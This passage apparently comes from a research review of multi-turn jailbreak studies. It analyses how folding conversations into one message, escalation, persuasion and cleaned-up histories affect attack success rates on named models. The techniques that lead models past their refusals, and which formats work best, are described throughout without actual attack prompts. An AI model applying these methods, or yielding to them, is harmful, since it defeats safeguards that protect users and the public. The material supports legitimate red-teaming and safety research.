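The replies in this dataset come from the model under attack, but they are more harmful than its usual replies because the worker saw two possible replies at every turn and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message and left the more harmful replies in the conversation history. Workers also varied in skill, and about 50 of them carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. The success ratings are uncertain too. When reviewers rated a sample again, agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, or 0.49 when they only had to distinguish success from failure.

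*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) largely avoided the problem of workers deciding when to stop, because its 5,784 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots had a planned length of 14 messages, counting both sides. The workers tried to make the bots say something offensive, and the dataset includes both safe and unsafe replies.

The researchers used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of several factors at once. It included the position of a reply in the conversation, how many of these tasks the worker had already done, how many the worker would eventually do, and which bot was replying. Practice and persistence both went with greater success. After allowing for them, each further position in the conversation still raised the log-odds of an unsafe reply by 0.14. The bot's first reply is the second message and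 its last is the fourteenth, so over the whole conversation the odds rise by a factor of

e^(12 × 0.14) ≈ 5.4

This is better evidence than MHJ that bots become more vulnerable as a conversation goes on, because differences in skill between workers are less likely to explain it. But it doesn't identify the cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that workers may have been discovering the particular bot's weaknesses, in which case the effect would come from workers adapting their attacks. The workers' own messages also became more offensive during the conversation, with the log-odds rising by 0.11 per position. Since these bots often copied what users wrote, more offensive messages may have led directly to more offensive replies, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation.

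*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) also introduces a fixed set of 180 conversations for comparing models, drawn from attacks on many different bots. A new model receives the recorded conversation and writes only the final reply, which is the only one evaluators judge. Every model therefore faces the same attacks, regardless of how skilled the attackers were. However, the earlier replies usually come from another model, so the new model is answering from a fabricated history.

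The three collections differ in what they preserve:

| Dataset | Attackers | Failures included? | Earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ (2024): 537 conversations | Professional red-teamers | No | Removed |
| Anthropic's attacks (2022): 38,961 conversations | 324 crowdworkers | Yes | From the model under attack, but the more harmful of two |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (2021): 5,784 conversations | Crowdworkers | Yes | From the bot under attack; usually from other bots in the fixed test |

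More recent collections add other kinds of attackers. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students in Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial messages each, and the researchers labelled the techniques used. All the students carried out multi-turn attacks, so the study has no single-message group for comparison.

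*RICoTA* (2025) uses 609 screenshots that users of Lee Luda, a Korean social chatbot, posted on an online forum. Some show users trying to "tame" the chatbot, or shape its responses to their preferences. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than a paid task is, and the replies come from the chatbot itself. But people choose what to post, and probably prefer striking conversations to dull failures, so the screenshots can't show how often such attempts succeed.

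Public contests also produce these conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) lists datasets from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. Contests can attract many more attackers than a laboratory study, but if entrants choose how many messages to send, the effect of dialogue still can't be separated from the effects of skill and persistence. To separate them, organisers would need to give each entrant comparable requests, randomly assign each request a limit of one message or several, allow equal time for both, and record every failure and restart.

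## Do attacks still work when the conversation is folded into one message?

Most jailbreaks that human red-teamers wrote as conversations still work as a single message. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the user messages from each MHJ conversation into one prompt and dropped the model's replies. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), has three fixed formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list, and a list inside a short piece of Python code. All three keep the user's words in their original order and add an instruction to answer every item.

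The target models were not the ones the red-teamers had attacked. Each target received every conversation once in its original multi-turn form, where it wrote its own replies, and once in each single-message format. GPT-4o judged the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far a response helps with a harmful request. A score of 0.25 or more counted as a successful attack, because that threshold best matched the verdicts of two human experts.

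| Target model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Folding the conversation into one message raised the attack success rate on Mistral 7B, lowered it on Llama 3 70B and had mixed effects on the two GPT models. The twelve results for individual formats average 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the original conversations. With one run per conversation, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points in any single comparison.

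Ha and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other datasets. CoSafe tests dialogues whose messages refer back to one another, and ATTACK_600 comes from Ren and colleagues' work on ActorAttack. The last column gives the average change across the three formats and four models:

| Dataset | Conversations | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, folded | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
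| MHJ | 537 | 2,732 | 1,096 | +1.8 points |
| CoSafe | 300 | 1,689 | 469 | +2.6 points |
| ATTACK_600 | 600 | 5,331 | 831 | +5.9 points |

The ATTACK_600 result supports Ren and colleagues' view that ActorAttack works because of its content, since folding did not weaken it.

The token counts also show that most of these attacks can't have depended on a long history. A conversation's count includes the model's replies, which folding removes without shortening the user's text, so the replies must have made up about 60% or more of the average MHJ conversation. The attacks worked about as well without them. On ATTACK_600, the folded prompts were a sixth as long as the conversations and worked slightly better.

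Folding appears to weaken attacks more when only the top score of 1 counts as success. By that standard, it lowered success in ten of the twelve comparisons on MHJ, by an average of about five percentage points across all twelve. The largest drop was on GPT-4o mini, from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Flattening the dialogues also reduced success much more in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests when only the highest rating counted. A folded attack may get some harmful material as often as a conversation does, but a complete answer less often, possibly because a single reply has to cover every question and has less room for the last.

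The two forms were also scored differently. For a conversation, the judge received only the final reply. A folded prompt produces one reply that answers every message, so harmful material in the answer to an earlier message could count for the folded version but not for the original.

### What folding leaves in place

Folding the conversation into one prompt removes the recorded dialogue, but the model can still build on its own answers. In the folded Ligurian request, it writes the menus first and then bases the shopping list on them. In a folded jailbreak, the model may likewise have answered four easier questions by the time it reaches the fifth. Those answers aren't marked as earlier assistant messages, but the model wrote them and they show it complying.

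The success of M2S therefore doesn't rule out that complying with earlier requests makes a model more likely to comply with later ones. In a stricter test, the model would read the whole list and answer only the last item. M2S does show that most of these attacks don't need separate turns. They also don't need to conceal their goal, because the model can read the most sensitive request before it answers the first one.

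### Three tries against one

In the paper's main result, folding raises success by up to 17.5 percentage points. This is the GPT-4o figure in the "best of the three" column, which counts an attack as successful if any of its three folded versions works, while the original conversation had only one run.

The problem is clearest on Llama 3 70B, where each format alone did worse than the original conversation, but taking the best of the three results for each conversation gave a score 3.6 points higher than the original. On GPT-4o, the formats gained 7.0 points on average, so more than half of the headline gain comes from picking the best result. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the best-of-three figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker may not be able to try every format.

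Retrying the original conversations would probably also have raised their score. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed MHJ conversations several times against five other models, with random sampling. The share that succeeded at least once in five tries was 10 to 33 percentage points higher than the share that succeeded in one, depending on the model and the judge. We can't subtract these figures from the M2S results, because five tries are more than three and the targets were different. But they show that repetition alone can produce gains as large as the headline gain.

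### A format can be an attack in itself

The three folded versions contain the same user text in the same order, but on GPT-4o their success rates range from 68.2% to 85.8%. This 17.6-point spread is as large as the headline gain, and differences in content can't explain it. Even the bulleted and numbered lists, which differ in little more than punctuation, are 13 points apart. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* describes M2S as rewriting a dialogue into a new jailbreak prompt, which seems more accurate than treating folding as a way to consolidate a conversation, as *One-Shot is Enough* does.

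Code-like text might get past safety training because most of that training used ordinary language. If so, it would also help with requests that had never been part of a conversation. Suppose the bookshop chatbot reveals a novel's ending when a tester puts a whole conversation into code. Before concluding that the conversation's content made the difference, the tester should try code that contains only a plain request for the ending. The M2S results include no such control, so some of the folded attacks may have succeeded for a different reason than the original conversations did.

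A format can also make a model more cautious. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that replace letters with look-alike characters, inside a template that labels the text as encoded. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar topics when the text was plain, but 99% of both when it was encoded. The researchers then put ordinary text in the same template. They found that on two of the four models tested, the template, rather than the look-alike characters, was the main reason the models stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

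So when a folded attack fails, the model may be refusing because of the format rather than because the attack lost its separate turns. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by folding harmless conversations in the same way and counting the refusals.

The effect of each format also varies between datasets and experiments. On Llama 3 70B, the code format scored 7.8 points below the original conversations from MHJ but 8.0 points above those from CoSafe. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) retested the same formats with a stricter success threshold of 0.70. In 50 attempts per format on GPT-4.1, the bulleted list and the code each succeeded 52% of the time, and the numbered list 34%. But in a larger experiment with five models, the numbered list was slightly ahead, at 36.0%, compared with 34.6% for bullets and 35.8% for code.

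Kim and colleagues also found that longer replies tended to get higher harmfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.34. Some correlation is expected because refusals are usually short. But if the judge also scores replies higher just for being longer, it will inflate the scores of folded prompts, which ask for several answers at once and so invite longer replies.

### Did any tactics lose force?

To find tactics that depend on having a conversation, Ha and colleagues sorted the attacks by tactic and counted how often a score fell from at least 0.75 to 0 after folding. They single out two tactics, inventing a moral dilemma and telling the model to continue after a refusal. The second plausibly depends on conversation, since a model reading a folded prompt has not yet refused anything.

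The counts give this conclusion little support. When the 18 conversations that told the model to continue after a refusal were folded into one message, the score collapsed in 1 and made the opposite change, from 0 to at least 0.75, in 2. Among the 77 that used a moral dilemma, it collapsed in 4 and made the opposite change in 13.

The same is true of the most common tactic, giving the task a context. Among the 463 conversations that used it, scores rose sharply after folding in 81 and collapsed in 11. These comparisons may overstate the gains, because the paper's overall M2S score for a conversation is the highest of its three folded results. If the tactic counts use that score, one successful format is enough for a rise, but all three must fail for a collapse. Either way, the data don't show that any tactic needs several messages.

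### The same text, whole or in pieces

M2S folds existing conversations into single prompts, whereas Gibbs and colleagues wrote single prompts and split them into conversations. Their prompts replace key words in a request with unrelated ones and include a list of the substitutions. In the paper's harmless example, "build an interesting birdhouse" stands for "write an academic paper". The single-message version contains both the list and the coded request. The conversation spreads the same text over several messages, with the coded request at the end.

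This experiment keeps the wording more constant than M2S does, but its conversations hardly resemble those in Crescendo or X-Teaming. They don't escalate, nobody adapts them to the model's answers, and the replies to fragments of a word list add very little. The experiment mostly tests whether splitting the text into turns matters by itself.

On average, the two formats' success rates were only about three points apart, but the difference was larger for some models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation.

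These percentages rest on very few attacks. Gibbs and colleagues labelled 382 cases by hand across eight models, or about 48 per model, and most of the attacks failed. The figures for Claude 3 Opus fit 12 successful attacks, with 5 that worked only in one format and 1 that worked only in the other, or 24 successful attacks, with 10 and 2. If these single-format attacks were equally likely to work in either format, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successes could be one attack out of three.

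Some attacks failed because the model did not understand the task. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of the single messages but only 58.6% of the conversations, and six of the eight models understood single messages more often. Counting only the prompts that the model understood raised the success rates from 21.0% to 28.7% for single messages and from 24.1% to 36.1% for conversations, so the gap grew to about seven points.

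Splitting a prompt seems to make it harder to follow, as with Laban and colleagues' ordinary tasks. The seven-point gap compares two different sets of prompts, though, because a model can understand a prompt in one format and not in the other. Gibbs and colleagues therefore also looked at prompts that the model had understood in both formats. Among these prompts too, most attacks that worked in only one format worked as conversations.

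The ciphers limit what we can conclude about ordinary language. In some prompts, the model also had to write its answer in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. When the model understood these prompts, conversations succeeded 54.1% of the time and single messages 38.6%. When the answer could be in plain English, the figures were 26.7% and 22.9%. Much of the advantage of conversations therefore appears only when the model has an unusual extra task.

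Uncoded requests rarely worked in early trials, so the researchers did not pursue them. Zhang and colleagues' findings on encoded text also raise the possibility that a model reacts to how a coded prompt looks rather than what it means. Gibbs and colleagues wrote harmless coded prompts that could have tested this, but used them only on separate safety filters.

### Why does MultiBreak find a growing advantage?

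Conversations seem to have a much larger advantage in the benchmark by Song and colleagues, which contains 10,389 prewritten attacks of two to six user messages each. Their lead over single-message attacks on the same harmful requests grew with the number of messages. In the five categories of harm where single messages had done worst, the success rate of six-message attacks was up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

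But this comparison changes the text along with the format. The single messages came from ADV-LLM, an existing attack generator, while the conversations came from language models that Song and colleagues trained over several rounds. In each round they kept the attacks that worked against a range of targets, rewrote promising borderline cases and discarded the rest. They describe no similar selection for the single messages. The result shows that these selected conversations beat another generator's single messages, which could be true even if splitting a text into turns had no effect.

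The upward trend is also hard to interpret because the two-message and six-message groups contain different harmful requests. Choosing the categories where single messages scored lowest also exaggerates the gain, since some of those scores were low by chance. The conversations don't depend on the target's replies, so folding each one into a single message would be straightforward and would give a much better estimate of the effect of format.

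The absolute success rates are also uncertain because the judges disagree so much. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of MultiBreak's attacks as successes and GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%. Human reviewers checked a sample of this model's answers. Llama Guard had flagged as harmful 60% of the answers they considered harmless, while GPT-4o mini had missed most of the ones they considered harmful.

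Comparing different texts is fairer when both formats are optimised. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) did this by training language models to manipulate an AI agent that can use tools. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, and an attacker allowed three messages reached 77.4%. The single-message attacker's prompts ended up about 70 tokens long, although much longer ones were allowed.

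### Newer models

The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues tested some stronger models than the original M2S study did. Folded attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, but all 500 attempts on GPT-5 and all 500 on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. The researchers did not run the unfolded conversations, so we can't tell whether folding made the attacks fail on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or whether those models would have resisted them anyway.

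Attacks in dialogue form can succeed against GPT-5. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed 40 dialogues on other models, 28 succeeded against GPT-5 by the looser of their two standards. The attacks and the judge differed from those behind the zero-out-of-500 result, so the contrast doesn't show that the dialogue format made the difference.

Their own flattening test is the strongest evidence against the M2S result. Flattening kept the invented replies, which M2S would have dropped, but success still fell on all four targets. By the looser standard, it fell from 100% to 62% on gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 94% on Qwen3-8B. When only the highest rating counted, success on Qwen3-8B fell from 98% to 22%.

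Much of the disagreement with M2S may come from how the attacks were made. People wrote the MHJ messages while attacking other models, so neither format benefited from tuning to the models in the M2S test. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used an automated search that tuned its attacks to the target, but only as dialogues. To find out how much this matters, the researchers could run the same search on flattened prompts and then test the most successful ones as dialogues.

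For the most recent models, the closest comparison involves everyday hazards rather than jailbreaks. Deng and colleagues found that combining user messages had a small average effect on safety, but the direction differed between groups of models. The share of cases handled safely rose by an average of 2.1 points among seven proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and fell by 5.2 points among six large open-weight models. The three models with the largest drops in safety also became less helpful by about 10 to 12 points, which suggests that they had trouble with the long combined request in general.

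## How much of the earlier conversation is needed?

Cutting part of a conversation is a harsher test than folding it into one message, which keeps all of the user's text. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson took multi-turn jailbreaks that had succeeded, dropped the earliest user messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote a new reply to each remaining message.

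Suppose the original attack reached score v_j at turn j, and its last k user messages reach score s_k when replayed. The effective horizon is

H_eff = min{k : s_k ≥ v_j − ε}

where ε is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept. In other words, it is the smallest number of final user messages that recovers the original score. If the last two messages of a five-message attack are enough and the last one alone is not, H_eff is 2. Dividing by the original length gives a ratio, here 2/5 or 0.4, so that attacks of different lengths can be compared. A ratio of 1 means that the attack needed all its messages. If even the full set fails to recover the score, the attack has no effective horizon.

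The researchers measured this for two automated attacks of at most five turns. The first, X-Teaming, targeted Llama 3.3 70B. The second, described in *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), targeted Llama 3.1 8B and used a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack over a whole conversation.

For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so these averages reveal how many attacks needed just the last message. If x is that share, then for X-Teaming

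0.5x + (1 − x) = 0.73

which gives x = 0.54. About 54% of the X-Teaming attacks worked with the last message alone. The same calculation gives 64% for TROJail.

For longer attacks, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. X-Teaming produced few successful five-turn attacks in the first sample, which used 200 harmful requests, so the researchers ran it again with 1,500. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.512.

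So half the user's messages were still needed on average. For a five-turn attack that is about 2.6 messages, compared with 1.5 for a two-turn attack by X-Teaming. Longer attacks needed more messages, but a smaller fraction of the total. Part of the fall in the ratio comes from how it is calculated, because an attack needs at least one message. The lowest possible ratio is therefore 0.5 for two turns and 0.2 for five.

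In the paper's worked example, the last of five messages scored 4 out of 5 when sent alone, and the last two together scored 5. The fourth message therefore added only one point. If a score of 4 had counted as a success, the horizon would have been 1.

### How much of this could be chance?

Lucky replays can shorten the measured horizon. To see how much this could matter, imagine that history has no effect at all, and that every replay, whatever its length, has a 20% chance of recovering the score. The probability that the horizon is k is then 0.2 × 0.8^(k−1). Averaging over the attacks that have a horizon gives these ratios:

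| User messages in the attack | Ratio from chance alone | Measured for X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.62 | about 0.5–0.6 |
| 4 | 0.56 | about 0.5–0.6 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The 20% is a value that fits, not a measured rate. The fit doesn't prove that chance produced the results, but it does mean we can't tell from the X-Teaming averages whether these attacks needed half their history or none of it.

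TROJail's results fit this model less well. Under the model, its two-turn ratio of 0.68 implies a success rate of 44% per replay, but that rate would give a five-turn ratio of 0.40, which is below the measured range. Either the history did matter in the longer attacks, or those attacks concerned harder requests and were less likely to work however many turns were used.

Even if the target doesn't sample randomly and always gives the same answer to the same text, one of the shortened versions may work by chance, because each is a different text.

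It would help to know how many attacks had no horizon and how often the full set of messages worked again, but *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* reports neither. If every replay had a 20% chance of success, about a third of five-message attacks would fail at every length and so have no horizon. It would also help to know whether longer versions kept working. If the last two messages contain all that an attack needs, replaying the last three or four should succeed too, whereas under chance alone only one in five of those replays would. The researchers did not repeat their replays, but they list repetition as a way to get more robust estimates.

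The individual successes are more informative than the average. If a last message succeeds when sent alone in a new conversation, the model can comply without the earlier history, even if it might refuse next time.

### Removing one turn at a time

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed a single earlier turn (the user's message and the model's reply) and left a note saying that a round of dialogue was missing. They kept everything else, including the final user message, and had the target model write a new final reply. This test doesn't involve searching for a version that works.

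Removing a turn from a successful attack made it fail in 47.1% of cases and did not change the outcome in the other 52.9%. Removing a turn from a failed attack made it succeed in 5.9% of cases.

Even so, an attacker may not be able to drop half the turns at once, because two turns may serve the same purpose. If a user mentions twice that a dinner must be vegetarian, either mention can be removed, but not both. The 47.1% is also uncertain because the note about missing dialogue may have made the model more cautious, and there was no control in which the model answered the unedited conversation again. He and colleagues therefore treat the test as an approximate guide to which turns matter.

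Even so, 47.1% is hard to reconcile with an average ratio of 0.5. A replay of the final messages should fail once it leaves out a turn that the attack needs. If each of the four earlier turns in a five-turn attack had an independent 47.1% chance of being necessary, the replay would need about four messages on average, for a ratio of 0.79. The ratio would be lower if the necessary turns tended to come late in the conversation or if some replays succeeded by chance. The two studies also used different attackers, and only He and colleagues kept the target's original replies to the remaining messages.

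### What do the last messages contain?

The last messages of an attack may repeat what came before. In the Ligurian dinner conversation, a request for a shopping list for "the second one" depends on the earlier turns, but the request can be understood alone if it names minestrone, trofie with pesto and baked sea bream. The horizon is then short because the final message repeats the content it needs. A short horizon of this kind supports the idea that content matters more than dialogue, but it doesn't show that the content of the earlier turns was irrelevant.

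TROJail's training may encourage this. It rewards the attacker when the target's replies are close in meaning to the original harmful request, and the reward counts for more in later turns. Xiong and colleagues chose this reward after finding that replies became steadily more relevant during successful attacks but not failed ones. TROJail also ends the conversation at the first success, so the last message in a successful attack is always the one that worked.

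He and colleagues examined the user messages in successful attacks on three models. In attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, a safety filter labelled 14% of first messages and 80% of fifth messages as unsafe. The figures were 2% and 46% for gpt-oss-20b, and 31% and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. The later messages were more openly harmful, which may help explain why some of them work alone. But they were not clearly closer in meaning to the original request, so they did not necessarily restate all of it.

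### An attack that depends on its opening

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that their attack depended more on early history. The attack gives the model a professional role and maintains it throughout the conversation. When they kept the final message the same and removed all but the last one or two parts of the history, the model complied less.

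The model complied less with the last two parts than with the last one alone. The researchers suggest that the middle of the conversation acts as noise once the opening is gone. If that is right, a single number can't describe how much history an attack needs, because adding a turn can make the attack weaker. An attack that works with its last message but fails with its last two has an effective horizon of 1, so the average horizon would not reflect the failure.

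This result is compatible with the short horizons. Li, Zhang and colleagues report how much the model complied on average after a particular cut to the conversation, while the effective horizon requires only that one of several cuts works. Average compliance can therefore fall even if most attacks have some shorter version that succeeds.

They also ran the attack live without any conversation history, so the target received each message as if it were the first. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate by 25.5 percentage points. The complete attack had succeeded on 94% of requests from the same benchmark, so without history it still worked on roughly two-thirds. Much of the attack did not depend on the dialogue, because each message still included the role and a softened version of the request.

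### Less history can help the attacker

Wei, Lee and Erichson gave attacks that had failed after five turns up to five more, using 159 harmful requests and six target models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These attacks did better when the target no longer had the whole conversation. If a long conversation weakened refusals regardless of what it contained, the attacks should have done best when the target still had all of it.

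With the whole conversation in context, the extra turns raised the attack success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points for X-Teaming and 14.2 for ActorAttack. Keeping only a short part of the conversation increased these gains to 17.4 and 19.2 points. Discarding only the turns in which the attack had gone off course gave gains of 10.5 and 14.2 points, so most of the improvement came from removing earlier history.

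Earlier refusals and warnings may be one reason. When Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal into a conversation, the model became less likely to comply later, wherever they put it. Shortening a stalled attack removes some of the target's cautious replies, and replaying the remaining messages replaces others with new ones.

The comparison may favour the shortened conversations, though. The researchers found them by replaying messages until a version scored at least as high as before, so some may have started from a better position than the original. The longer conversations went through no such selection. For ActorAttack, the replays also raised the average number of queries per request from 6.1 to 8.6. For X-Teaming, the total fell slightly, from 17.1 to 16.3, because the attacks then succeeded sooner. So extra queries can't explain the X-Teaming gain, but selecting a favourable starting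 point might explain part of it.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Turns that aren't needed in the model's context may still help the attacker work out what to ask. A tester might spend three messages learning that the bookshop chatbot won't name a murderer but will discuss motives, then ask about a motive that only one character has. That fourth message might get the chatbot to give away the ending in a new conversation too, but the tester would not have thought of it without the first three.

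Wei, Lee and Erichson have some evidence for this. During training, TROJail normally gives equal credit to every message in a conversation where its attacker succeeds. The researchers tried removing or reducing the credit for messages before the effective horizon. Removing it improved the trained attacker in five of nine comparisons and made it worse in four. Reducing it improved the attacker in all nine, by an average of 6.9 points. We would expect this if early messages help the attacker find good later ones.

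The evidence is fragile, however, because the researchers used one of the three benchmarks to pick the best of three levels of partial credit for each target model. On that benchmark, one level raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B by 9.5 points and another lowered it by 8.3. An effect this sensitive to the setting may be weak evidence about the role of early messages.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) more directly compares the effects of what the target has in its history and what the attacker remembers. An attack that left failed turns in the conversation succeeded 35.6% of the time. Deleting those turns raised this only to 36.1% if the attacker forgot them too, but to 48.3% if the attacker remembered them. The complete method, which has a more elaborate form of memory, reached 51.1%.

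The failed turns were therefore useful to the attacker even when they were no longer in the target's context. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that old refusals hold an attack back, since removing them barely helped by itself. But an attacker without the refusal in its own context may well repeat the message that caused it, which would hide any benefit from the cleaner history.

### When the first message is enough

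An attacker can also do its learning before the conversation starts. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, trained a small language model to attack other models with persuasion techniques from social psychology, such as storytelling and appeals to logic. Each conversation could last five turns. The researchers tested it on 543 harmful requests against four open models:

| Target model | Success with the first message | Success within three turns | Average turn of first success |
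|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 79.7% | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 92.6% | 1.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 81.2% | 1.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 93.6% | 1.37 |

Depending on the target, about two-thirds to five-sixths of the successes came with the first message. The conversations continued after that, so most of the later turns followed a jailbreak and can't have contributed to it. Someone who saw only the complete five-turn transcripts might conclude that prolonged persuasion had led the model to comply.

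The length of a conversation therefore depends partly on the stopping rule. TROJail ends at the first success. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the attacking model controls when the conversation ends. A five-turn attack in one study may have needed all five turns, while one in another may have succeeded on the first turn and then continued.

PsychJail's early successes also result from its training. The reward divides the harmfulness score by the turn number, so a success at turn one earns twice as much as the same success at turn two. During training, the average first success moved one to three turns earlier, depending on the target. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this reward largely turned the method into a single-message attack, although they argue that it doesn't, because a well-trained model will refuse a direct request at the start. The attacker learned opening messages that these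 models usually accepted.

Doing so did not make it less effective. Averaged over the same benchmarks and targets, PsychJail succeeded on 87.3% of requests and TROJail on 86.2%. Against these four models, all small and now old, an attacker with enough practice seldom needs a conversation. Later turns still raised the success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points by the third message, but the study doesn't show whether the gain came from the conversation history or from the extra attempts.

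Some of what the attacker learned applied only to its target. When the researchers replayed successful conversations unchanged on the other three models, 41% to 67% succeeded, depending on which model the conversations came from. They replayed whole conversations, so these figures don't show how often the opening message alone was enough on a new model.

Jailbreaks can also succeed early when the attacker isn't rewarded for speed. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports 15 automated conversations of up to ten rounds with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. In the other jailbreak, GPT-5.2 refused the opening request but complied in the second round, after the attacker presented the request as a security exercise. Replaying that second message alone in a new conversation would show whether the earlier refusal affected the model's response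 or only the attacker's next message.

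## Does the order of messages matter, or only their amount?

In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues report two experiments on this question. One compares an escalating attack with repeating the same request, and the other changes the order in which sensitive questions arrive while keeping the number of turns the same. Escalation did at least as well as the alternatives on every model, but neither experiment changes only the order.

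### Asking again or working up to it

The comparison with repeated requests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. In the first condition, the attacker simply made the request. In the second, the attacker reworded the request slightly after each refusal and asked again, up to ten times. In the third, the attacker used FITD, which starts with harmless questions and escalates, also within ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 4.

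| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Asking again added only two to six percentage points. FITD did 35 to 59 points better than asking again, a gap far larger than chance would produce with 100 requests. A conversation of ten turns is clearly not enough by itself. Li and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with the attacker's organisation of the conversation contributing something beyond the amount of context.

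However, the two kinds of conversation differ in more than their organisation. FITD's harmless questions add relevant information to the context, while repeating the request adds almost nothing new. Ten turns of each may also contain different amounts of text, because refusals are usually short and answers to harmless questions can be long. FITD also asks several different questions, any of which might get a reply that the judge counts as a success.

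The most serious difference is that the attacker in the repeated condition asks again only after a refusal. By the tenth attempt, the history contains nine refusals, whereas FITD's history contains none because the attack deletes them. Neutral filler would contain neither refusals nor steps towards the goal.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose every request had a 12% chance of success on GPT-4o each time, and earlier attempts made no difference. Ten attempts would then succeed on

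1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 72%

of requests, but the repeated condition reached only 18%. One explanation is that requests differ, and GPT-4o refuses most of them however often someone asks. Another is that the refusals in the history make further refusals more likely. Sending each reworded request in a new conversation would help to separate the two.

### What do refusals in the history do?

Conversations that start with a refusal rarely end in a jailbreak. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran automated five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages. The model's first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and only 6.6% of those produced an unsafe reply. The rate across all conversations was 54.7%, which implies about 74% for those that didn't start with a refusal. The researchers attribute this to the refusal staying in the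 context until the end.

That may be part of the reason, but models are also more likely to refuse the requests that are hardest to jailbreak. In this study, they refused 49% of the opening messages from a public benchmark of direct questions and 12% of those written by the researchers' own red-teamers. When a model refuses the opening message, there are also only four of the five chances left to jailbreak it.

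An experiment can avoid these problems by putting different histories before the same request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this with nine current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, for example by asking which one deserves a particular criticism. Every model received every request ten times with each history.

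A refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance with the next request by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points on five models. It raised compliance on two others, by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Claude Opus 4.5. So refusals in the context affect later answers, and on most of these models they would make a persistent attacker less likely to succeed.

The effect was different when the refused request was a more extreme version of the one that followed. Opus 5's compliance rate rose from 29.3% when asked directly to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan also tested requests from public benchmarks that six of the models sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more likely to comply with the benchmark requests after refusing a larger one.

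Compliance with the opinion request fell in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, when they first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. If any extra context weakened refusals, or if one act of cooperation led to another, compliance should have risen. The result may not hold for longer conversations or harmful requests, because the test used only one opening question and then asked for opinions a cautious model might avoid, not for dangerous material.

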